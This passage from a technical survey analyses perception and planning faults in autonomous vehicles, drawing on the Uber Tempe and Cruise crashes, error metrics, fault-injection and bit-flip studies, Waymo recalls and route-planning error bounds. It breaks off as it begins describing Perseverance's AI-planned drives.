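The required deceleration is 1.7 metres per second squared at 60 metres, 4.6 at 25 metres and about 8, which is full braking, at 16 metres. If perception never reports the van, the car never brakes for it and hits it at 50 km/h.

Testing perception alone can miss a dangerous fault. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) ran complete driving programs in a simulator while varying the traffic, weather and road grip. They found 17 new bugs in Autoware and 13 in a second program. In one case, a barely noticeable error in the perceived distance to an object caused the planner to malfunction when it computed a path.

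### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The system had reported no sensor failure, and it had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software made of her:

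| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
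| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so with each change it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known motion. The software could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

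Lidar had tracked her for four seconds, and a program that kept those positions could have projected her path into the car's lane even with the wrong labels.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system still could not avoid the collision within its limits. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard only to soften an impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her.

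The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres away when the delay began and travelled 19 metres before it ended. Removing the delay alone would have helped only moderately, because braking could still build up only slowly. A rough calculation gives an impact speed of about 50 km/h if the woman had still been in the way, or about 35 km/h with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, 20 metres per second cubed. The system lost much more time through its wrong predictions. The car was 107 metres away when it first detected her, and braking at 2 metres per second squared from that point would have stopped it in time.

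After the crash, Uber removed the delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software. The new software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran the test itself, and because the new software contained other changes, the result does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

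Volvo's emergency braking was switched off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly before Uber's software detected the emergency. In 17 variations, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the impact speed was below 10 mph.

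The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

The usual scores for object detectors don't account for how a car would respond to an error. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision combines the two over a range of confidence thresholds. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in an adjacent lane lowers recall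 as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

One alternative is to compare the plans that follow from correct and incorrect perception. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the map and the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects. Their score, PKL (planning KL-divergence), is

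PKL = Σ_Δ Σ_x p_Δ(x) · ln( p_Δ(x) / q_Δ(x) )

where p_Δ(x) is the predicted probability that the car will be at position x after Δ seconds, given the true objects, and q_Δ(x) is the same probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the car has two possible positions, stopped or driving on, and that the true objects give these probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the detector misses a pedestrian in front of the car and the probabilities become 10% and 90%, the score is 1.76. If it misses a car in a side street and they become 89% and 11%, the score is 0.0005. Average precision would count one missed object in each case.

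In tests on recorded traffic, PKL penalised missed vehicles more heavily when they were close or fast. The nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, stayed roughly the same. PKL gave a leading detector its worst score for a moment when it detected a nonexistent object directly in front of the car, which made the truck ahead appear to be reversing. Philion and colleagues also showed people pairs of flawed detections on which the two scores disagreed. In 79% of 730 responses, people agreed with PKL about which was more dangerous, but some participants' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

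The main weakness of PKL is that it depends on one trained planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that the score can change with the planner's training data, and that the size of the score has no clear physical meaning. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) adds that a bad score may reflect a weak planner, since a better one might tolerate the same detection errors.

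Kaul and colleagues measure each error by the braking it would require, without using a planner. For a phantom, they apply the braking formula from the van example in every frame, using the speed at which the car approaches the phantom, and multiply the average braking by the phantom's duration. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking it would have required at any moment. In one recording, a phantom stayed roughly 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. The calculated braking never exceeded 1.6 metres per second squared, but it added up to 26 km/h of needless slowing. In another, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, and the required braking peaked at 2.4 metres per second squared. Across two datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

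These measures sound more relevant to safety than average precision, but the evidence that they predict driving better is mixed. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and drove each over 36 urban routes. They then correlated each detector's scores with its number of collisions:

| Score | Correlation with collisions |
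|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted toward nearby objects | 0.96 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.90 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.77 |
| Shift at the end of the planned path | 0.65 |

The planner-based scores did worst. Schreier and colleagues measured the shift in metres instead of using PKL, tested only one planner, and had only 16 data points, so the ranking could change. The ranking is also compatible with the argument for weighing errors individually, because a detector that misses many objects will usually miss many important ones. Average precision can therefore rank whole detectors well without identifying which error would cause a crash.

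Later work also tries to connect scores to outcomes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks a score based on simple geometry against collision rates in simulation. *EPSM* (2025) rates object-detection and lane-detection errors together, because the danger of one can depend on the other.

### Injected hallucinations

Another way to measure consequences is to introduce errors deliberately and observe the car's response. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the information about surrounding vehicles as it passed from perception to control. They call any such false perception a hallucination, whichever sensor or network might have caused it. In their simulation, a car had to cross a one-way street where five vehicles had right of way. The controller predicted gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to arrive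 in the middle of one.

The researchers ran the crossing 8,695 times without error injection and 9,661 times with it switched on. The table gives the odds of a collision (the probability of a collision divided by the probability of none) relative to the odds in the runs without injection. Collisions occurred in only about 1% of the runs without injection.

| Injected error | Relative odds of a collision |
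|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the field of view is blind | 4.92 |
| Positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Distances are wrong by a common factor | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Errors of the same type had very different effects. Hiding or inventing the first crossing vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.09, but doing the same with the third reduced them to 0.24 times the baseline. Rotating positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the traffic in this scenario, for example its direction and speed. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

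Errors that could last for a whole run multiplied the odds by 3.86, compared with 2.34 for intermittent errors. These ratios understate the effect of a lasting error, because the researchers gave it only a 1% to 50% chance of occurring in a run.

The car also passed 1.6 metres closer to other vehicles on average when the injection was switched on. That result is harder to interpret, because the distance shrank nearly as much at a probability of 1% as at 50%. At 1%, almost all the runs meant to have a lasting error contained none, so some other difference between the runs with and without injection probably contributed.

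### Where and when a bit flips

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied hardware faults in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Its network estimates the lanes and the vehicle ahead and also predicts the car's path, so it spans perception and part of planning. The researchers flipped two bits at a time in the stored weights, because common error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs, so they needed a way to find the dangerous ones:

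1. They ranked the weights by (g·w)², where w is the weight and g measures how strongly the error in the predicted path responds to it.
2. Among the top 100 weights, they tried individual bits and kept the one that pushed the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction, such as to the left. They then repeated the search for the second bit.
3. In the simulated drive, they waited for a dangerous moment before activating the flips. One such moment was when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead with less than about 2.5 seconds between them, and another was when it was close to a lane line.

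They counted two hazards, following too closely and leaving the lane. Without flips, the rates were 0% and 1%.

| Choice of bits | Random moment: too close / out of lane | Dangerous moment: too close / out of lane |
|---|---|---|
| Any two bits | 0.5% / 1% | 0.5% / 1% |
| Random pair from the 20 top-ranked weights | 3% / 1% | 1.5% / 1% |
| Targeted search | 31% / 68% | 42.25% / 76% |

Zhao and colleagues report 29.56 times as many hazards as the best earlier method. They add the full method's rates for the two hazards, which gives 118.25%, and divide by the best baseline's 4%. The sum can exceed 100% because one run can produce both hazards. Faults in the same targeted bits at random moments give 99%, about 25 times the baseline, so most of the gain comes from the choice of bits.

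Choosing the moment of the fault mainly shortened the average time to a hazard, from 6.50 to 3.64 seconds, which leaves a driver or monitor less time to respond. The experiment may understate the value of timing, because the "random" moments all came from a part of the drive in which the car was already fast and close to the vehicle ahead. Waiting for a dangerous moment did not increase hazards when the bits were chosen less carefully.

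The targeted rates apply to a deliberate attack or an extremely unlucky fault. Flipping two bits at random almost never produced a hazard, even at a dangerous moment.

### What masks errors, and when masking fails

Many perception errors disappear before they affect the car, because cameras and other sensors supply new data many times a second and other components often hold the same information. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), random single faults in a driving system caused no hazardous situation. The system tracked obstacles over time, so an obstacle stayed in its model of the world when detection briefly failed. A separate component that detected free road space protected the car from obstacles the detector had missed. Repeated faults made the car more vulnerable, especially in lane keeping.

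Repeated frames help most when their errors are independent. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of missing an object in each frame, it will miss the object in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 cases. But if one object in a hundred is of a kind the network never recognises, the chance of missing an object in all five frames is at least 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. A bit flip in a stored weight has a similar effect, since it corrupts the network's output for every frame.

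In the simulated car of Schreier and colleagues, the software reported an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. Such a rule removes phantoms that appear for a single frame, but at ten frames a second it delays the report of a real object by 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres.

Combining different kinds of sensor should help with lasting errors, because a fault in a camera does not affect a radar. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested this on Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines cameras and lidar. A search program varied the settings of simulated camera and lidar faults until it found some that caused safety violations despite the combined sensors. Experiments with physical equipment supported the findings. Because the search deliberately looked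 for failures, it does not show how often they would occur in traffic.

Faults can also reinforce each other. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts such combinations in a separate category. For example, a cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light. Frames that arrive out of sync can combine with delayed radar echoes to produce duplicate objects.

Repeated frames, multiple sensors and tracking all fail together when the error is in a component they share. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, and it kept receiving new measurements of the woman until it hit her. But all of these data passed through the same path prediction, which discarded her earlier positions whenever her label changed. This disabled the tracking that might have corrected the labels.

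## Faults in trajectory planning and manoeuvre decisions

Unlike a path-tracking fault, which makes a car wander off its planned path, a planning fault usually leaves the car stable and on a planned path that leads to the wrong place. The lower levels carry out the wrong decision accurately, so their measurements look normal.

### Accurate execution of a wrong decision

Let x be the car's position, r the position that the planner asked for at that moment, and x* the position that a correct plan would have asked for. The car's distance from where it should be is

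x − x* = (x − r) + (r − x*)

Path tracking measures and reduces the first bracket, the vehicle's deviation from the plan. It cannot reduce the second, the plan's deviation from where the vehicle should be (x*), because it never receives x*. Suppose a car should wait at a stop line, but the planner sends it 6 metres into the junction. If path tracking keeps the car within 10 centimetres of the plan, it measures a deviation of at most 10 centimetres, while the car is about 6 metres from where it should be. A better tracking controller would reduce only the 10 centimetres.

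If a wrong decision stays in effect for three seconds, motor control may issue 3,000 commands in that time, each a correct response to its reference. The trajectory planner produces 6 to 30 new plans in the same period, but if its assessment of the scene is wrong, each plan will usually contain the same error.

To detect an error in the plan, a component has to check the plan against information such as the positions of obstacles, the map or the traffic rules. Measuring how far the car deviates from the plan does not reveal the error. The check also fails if it relies on the same wrong estimate as the planner.

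### Why smooth networks have trouble with discrete choices

Some planning errors come from the form of the network and would occur even with good training data. Suppose the broken-down van from the perception example stands in the middle of a wide one-way street, with room to pass on both sides. Drivers leave the same clearance as before, so the car's centre passes 2.3 metres to the left or right of the van's. A network learns from recordings of these drivers to output one sideways position y, counted as positive to the left. If training minimises the squared error, the network looks for the y that minimises

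p·(y − 2.3)² + (1 − p)·(y + 2.3)²

where p is the share of drivers who passed on the left. The answer is the average, y = 2.3·(2p − 1). If half the drivers went each way, y is 0 and the car drives into the middle of the van. If 70% went left, y is 0.92 metres, which is still a collision because the two centres have to be at least 1.8 metres apart, the width of each vehicle. The average clears the van only when at least 89% of the drivers chose the same side, although every driver in the recordings passed safely.

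A planner can avoid averaging the paths to the left and right of a van by producing several candidate paths and picking one, but it then has to keep to its choice. When the left and right paths score almost equally, small changes in the camera image can reverse their order from one update to the next. A car that alternates between them ten times a second also drives down the middle, towards the van. At 50 km/h, a car that limits its sideways acceleration to 2 metres per second squared has to settle on a side about 21 metres before the van. If it gets closer without settling, it has to brake.

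A second difficulty has to do with continuity. In most networks, a small change in the input can produce only a limited change in the output. The Lipschitz constant L gives the limit:

|f(s) − f(s′)| ≤ L·|s − s′|

for any two inputs s and s′. Fully connected and convolutional networks with the usual fixed curves in their units all have a finite L.

A network whose output varies smoothly with its input causes trouble when it steers a car left across oncoming traffic. The car can go first or yield, so when the oncoming car crosses the area where their paths meet, the turning car has to be either short of that area or beyond it. Some starting positions on the approach call for yielding and others for going first. If one smooth network controls the car throughout, the car's position at that moment varies continuously with its starting position, from short of the area to beyond it. Some starting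 positions therefore put the car in the area at the same time as the oncoming car.

The range of dangerous starting positions can be very narrow. Suppose the shared area is 9.5 metres long and moving the start by one metre changes the car's position at the critical moment by at most L metres. The dangerous range is then at least 9.5/L metres wide, which is 9.5 centimetres for L = 100 and about a millimetre for L = 10,000. A steeper response (a larger L) therefore makes collisions rarer, but it makes the planner harder to verify. Verification programs compute every state the car could reach, and a steep response spreads a tiny uncertainty at the start into a range of states too wide to be useful.

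A smooth planner can avoid the problem by always yielding, which is safe but slow. At the broken-down van, a car that cannot settle on a side can still stop in front of it, but the left turn with both options open has no safe position between them.

Researchers have tested the argument in a simulated left turn, using small networks with two layers of ten units. They started the car within a 10-centimetre stretch of road. A hundred runs were too few to show whether a single network was safe, but when the researchers sampled more densely, with up to a million starting states, they found runs in which the car was in the shared area at the wrong time.

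The researchers then used one network to choose between stopping, yielding and proceeding, and a separate network for each option to control the car's motion. Because this choice is discrete, the reachable states split into three separate groups. A verification program confirmed that none of these groups overlapped with the oncoming car for starting positions within a 30-centimetre range. The result also held when the car updated its forecast of the oncoming car's arrival and chose again several times, although repeated choices enlarged the set of states that the program had to check.

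The proof applies to a simplified model in which the forecast of the other car is correct. The benefit comes more from the discrete choice than from the number of networks. A single network that outputs several candidate paths, with a rule for picking one, makes the same kind of jump.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Separate responses are of little use if the software picks the wrong one. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, then chose the wrong response and dragged her along the road. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the filing and drew safety lessons from them.

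The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated across the junction. A pedestrian crossing against her signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her and hit her at 30 km/h.

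Prediction and planning played some part in this first impact. The car's learned prediction model correctly forecast that the woman would leave its lane in time, so the car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she was in the lane. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Shortly before the Nissan hit her, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The planner checked both paths against the car's own trajectory but did not account for a possible collision between the woman and the Nissan.

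Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by requesting braking 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane, which would have left no time for detection. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. Koopman considers this a weak defence for an industry that advertises superhuman reactions, and points out that the car had tracked her until the Nissan hit her. Responding then would have given it another 2.1 seconds.

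The decision that led to the dragging came after the impact:

1. The car's sensors registered a collision. The software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian, so it did not matter here that it had stopped classifying the woman as one.
2. To determine which side of the car had been hit, the software looked up where it had last tracked the object. The lidar could see only one of her legs, which was raised and pointing toward the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
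3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software chose a less drastic response, which was to pull over in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But the map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, and the software rejected the spot.

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second and then drove on. It dragged the woman about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

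The woman's body resisted the car's motion until one wheel spun, and the growing mismatch between the wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without the mismatch, it might have driven on for up to 30 metres. In this case an abnormal reading appeared at a low level of control, but only because the manoeuvre was already injuring someone, and the software never identified a person as the cause.

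Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. Koopman therefore treats it as a case of functional insufficiency. The prediction model was a deep neural network. The published report is heavily redacted and does not make clear whether the component that classified the type of impact was also learned.

Koopman argues that Cruise's car should have needed a remote operator's approval before it moved again. Operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. How long software can safely take to check a decision depends on what the car is doing meanwhile. Uber's car in Tempe waited a full second when it had no time to spare. Cruise's car hardly waited, although it was standing still and a few seconds in a blocked lane would have done little harm.

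Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, the software could make a car pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". Krisher (2023) reports that cars with the new software stay where they are in similar cases. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to tell officials about the dragging.

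### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's filings with NHTSA supply a longer series of cases. US manufacturers must report safety defects to the agency, and in a robotaxi the defect can be in the driving software. Six of Waymo's recalls from 2025 and 2026 involve the car's response to something on the road. The first four rows of the table come from the filings and the last two from news accounts of them.

| Recall | What the car perceived | What it decided | What happened | Remedy |
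|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains (25E034, May 2025) | Unclear | Unclear | 16 collisions, no injuries | New software |
| School buses (25E084, December 2025) | A school bus stopped with its lights flashing or stop arm out | To drive on, so as not to block the bus | 12 citations, no collisions | New software |
| Flooded roads (26E026, May 2026) | Water that might be impassable | To slow down but not stop | An empty car drove into a flooded lane | Interim: limits on service by weather and map |
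| Construction zones (26E035, June 2026) | The zone, in some cases perhaps not at all | To avoid other freeway hazards first, in some cases | 13 cars entered closed areas | Interim: limits on freeway driving; later new software |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086, November 2026) | Not stated | To enter a closed lane and continue in it | 11 incidents, no collisions | Interim: no freeway trips; software in development |
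| Officers directing traffic (26E087, November 2026) | An officer's signal to stop, then a blocked view of the officer | To stop, then to move off | One collision | New software |

The school bus case is the clearest example of a wrong decision based on correct perception. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature did not cause this kind of error until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and it then prioritised clearing the way over waiting. The defect arose from combining the old rule with the new predictor, so testing either part alone could easily have missed it.

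NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had come out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes. In one, Michigan Public (2025) reports, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Perception also worked in the flood case, at least in part. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit and carried on at reduced speed. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather. A car can reasonably drive through a shallow puddle or stop before deep water. Driving slowly into deep water is a compromise between these actions, like the average path that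 hits the van. But the filing leaves the cause field blank, so there is no evidence that the network was averaging.

According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the filing, a police officer at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop on 8 May 2026, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The usual danger at this level is holding a decision for too long, but here the software apparently dropped the order to stop when the officer was out of view. Such an order should stay in force until the officer lifts it.

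The remaining filings do not establish whether perception or planning failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions with gates and chains to how the car detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) cites wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs, which Waymo describes as a failure of recognition. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane on 18 May. Their shared software is a much more likely cause than seven independent hardware faults on one day, because cars with identical software can easily make the same error at similar cones.

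None of the four filings states whether the part at fault was learned. The form's field for the cause is blank in three of them and marked "not reported" in the fourth. The school bus filing comes closest, because it identifies a changed method of prediction. Waymo's prediction is learned, so that change may well have involved a neural network, but the rule about priority vehicles could be hand-written. The news accounts of the November recalls do not name a component either. The series therefore gives examples of wrong decisions on the road, but it cannot show whether learned planners make more of them than classical ones.

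### Remedies that restrict the route

In three of the six recalls, Waymo first responded by limiting where or when its cars could drive. After the flood in San Antonio, it changed its maps and weather limits the same day, but in May 2026 NHTSA still listed the final remedy as under development. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the events of 18 May, began installing new software on 16 June, and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

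These measures work at the level of route planning, keeping the car away from situations that trigger the wrong decision without correcting the software. They are quick to apply, but they require knowing in advance where those situations will occur. Waymo can look up flood-prone roads and planned roadworks, but an officer may start directing traffic at any junction, and school buses stop on ordinary streets throughout a city. In the school bus case, the first known event was on 22 September 2025 and the last cars received the new software on 17 November, so some cars drove with the defect for eight weeks.

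New software has not always fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school bus remedy had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo reported that it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The freeway remedy did not prevent further incidents either. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into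 zones where people were working. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action in response to the May incidents. The ban also covers driverless testing and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the deficiencies. Waymo suspended freeway service in other states as well, but its cars still drive on ordinary streets.

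### Waymo's crash record

The recalls contrast with a good record on injuries. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that, as of November 2025, Waymo's own data showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes per million miles were falling. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles nevertheless tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road.

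The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because an injury rate barely reflects wrong decisions that happen to cause no harm. The six recalls list 17 collisions, 16 of which were with gates, chains and similar barriers and hurt nobody. In most of the other events, the wrong decision reduced the safety margin without causing a crash. A car that drives past a stopped school bus can still brake for a child, and Waymo stresses in its filing that the sensors for detecting people kept working. But because the car did not stop for the bus as it should have, the child's safety depends on detection and braking alone.

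The absence of collisions in these cases is also weak evidence that the decisions were safe. At the usual 95% confidence level, twelve passes without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 22% per pass. The true risk is surely far lower, but twelve cases are too few to show that.

An average over all driving can also hide situations where the cars do worse than people. A robotaxi that never speeds or drives drunk could have far fewer injury crashes overall and still enter closed lanes more often than human drivers. To test this, researchers would need to know how often people make the same mistakes. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on that recall, but the filing does not include the figures.

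## Faults in route and task planning

A fault in a route or task plan may not show until the lower levels have carried out thousands of correct commands in the wrong direction. Often the machine loses only time, and for one common kind of fault a short proof gives an upper limit on that loss. The limit does not hold when the plan omits something that the machine cannot pass.

### Graph search with learned costs

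A route planner treats the street map as a graph. Junctions are the nodes, the stretches of road between them are the edges, and each edge has a cost, usually the expected time to drive it. The planner searches for the sequence of edges from start to destination with the lowest total cost. The classic method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outward from the start:

1. It gives the start a time of zero and every other junction a time of infinity.
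2. It picks the unfinished junction with the lowest time and calculates how long each neighbour would take to reach through it. If the result is lower than the neighbour's current time, it replaces that time.
3. It marks the junction as finished, and repeats step 2 until it reaches the destination.

The search never needs to recheck a finished junction, because no edge takes negative time and so a path through junctions that are further away cannot be quicker.

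Planners usually use learning to estimate the edge weights. A network predicts the travel time for each edge from the hour, the weather and recent traffic, and the search adds up the predictions. *Learning Hierarchical Control Systems for Autonomous Systems with Energy Constraints* (Vallon, Pustilnik and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design of this kind for battery-powered vehicles. Each edge has an estimated time and energy use, and the planner improves both estimates as vehicles complete their trips. A wrong estimate can change how the planner ranks routes, but it cannot add a road that is not on the map.

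*OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to open ground. It prompts a vision-language model with a description of passable terrain, and the model scores how well each pixel of a camera image matches that description. *OWLS* converts these scores into a map of how fast a rover can go at each point, and a classical planner finds the quickest path across it.

### A limit on lost time

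Let T(r) be the true time for route r and P(r) the predicted time, and let every prediction be off by at most ε. The planner picks the route with the lowest prediction. Then

T(chosen) ≤ P(chosen) + ε ≤ P(best) + ε ≤ T(best) + 2ε

The outer two steps use the limit on the prediction error. The middle step holds because the planner would have picked the truly best route if its prediction had been lower. The chosen route is therefore at most 2ε slower than the best one. Here is an example with ε = 3 minutes:

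| Route | Predicted time | True time |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 22 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Riverside | 23 minutes | 20 minutes |
| City centre | 27 minutes | 30 minutes |

The planner picks the ring road and loses 5 minutes, within the limit of 6. It could never pick the city centre, because with errors of at most 3 minutes, the predicted time is at least 27 minutes for that route and at most 23 for the riverside.

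An error in predicted travel time that is the same for every route does not change which route the planner chooses. If the network misses rain that adds ten minutes to every route, the car arrives late but still takes the right route. When errors differ between routes, the chosen route tends to take longer than predicted, because the search favours routes whose times the network has underestimated. If every prediction is within 10% of the true time, the chosen route takes at most 1.1/0.9 times as long as the fastest one, or about 22% longer.

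### Constraints missing from the plan

The proof holds only if the prediction error on every route is within a finite bound ε. Suppose a bridge on the ring road has closed and the map does not show it. The true travel time by that route is infinite, and so is the error. A car that meets the closure after 18 minutes, drives back and takes the riverside road arrives after 56 minutes. If it has no room to turn around, it may not arrive. Training the network on more traffic data would not help, because the network predicts travel times on the assumption that the road is open.

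Planners handle a known closure by removing the edge from the graph or giving it infinite cost. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes ENav, the onboard planner of NASA's Perseverance rover, which divides the ground into cells and assigns infinite cost to any cell that is too steep or that violates a keep-in or keep-out zone drawn by the operators. Cells that the cameras have not yet covered get a finite cost somewhat above that of flat ground, so a hazard there raises a route's cost only slightly until a camera image or an operator reveals it.

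Battery charge is also a constraint, and a small error in predicting energy use can have a large effect. If a bus has 100 kilowatt-hours available and the planner expects a day's work to take 95, the bus will run out of charge before it reaches the depot if the work takes 10% more than that. Vallon and colleagues note that simple range predictions for electric buses can be off by up to a factor of ten. Operators then have to tow buses, cancel trips or even discard a whole month's plan.

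To be cautious, Mars rover planners overestimate energy needs and how long activities take. Their time estimates are on average 28% too long, so the rover does less each day than it could. Learning from past trips could recover some of that time, but Vallon and colleagues warn that a poor rule for when to update the estimates can make the whole system unstable.

### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

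Operators cannot quickly correct a rover's wrong route on Mars because a signal from Earth takes about 20 minutes to arrive. They send a plan and see the result only afterwards. For 28 years, human drivers planned every rover route, usually with waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance instead followed waypoints written by Claude, a language model from Anthropic.

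JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, ran the test:

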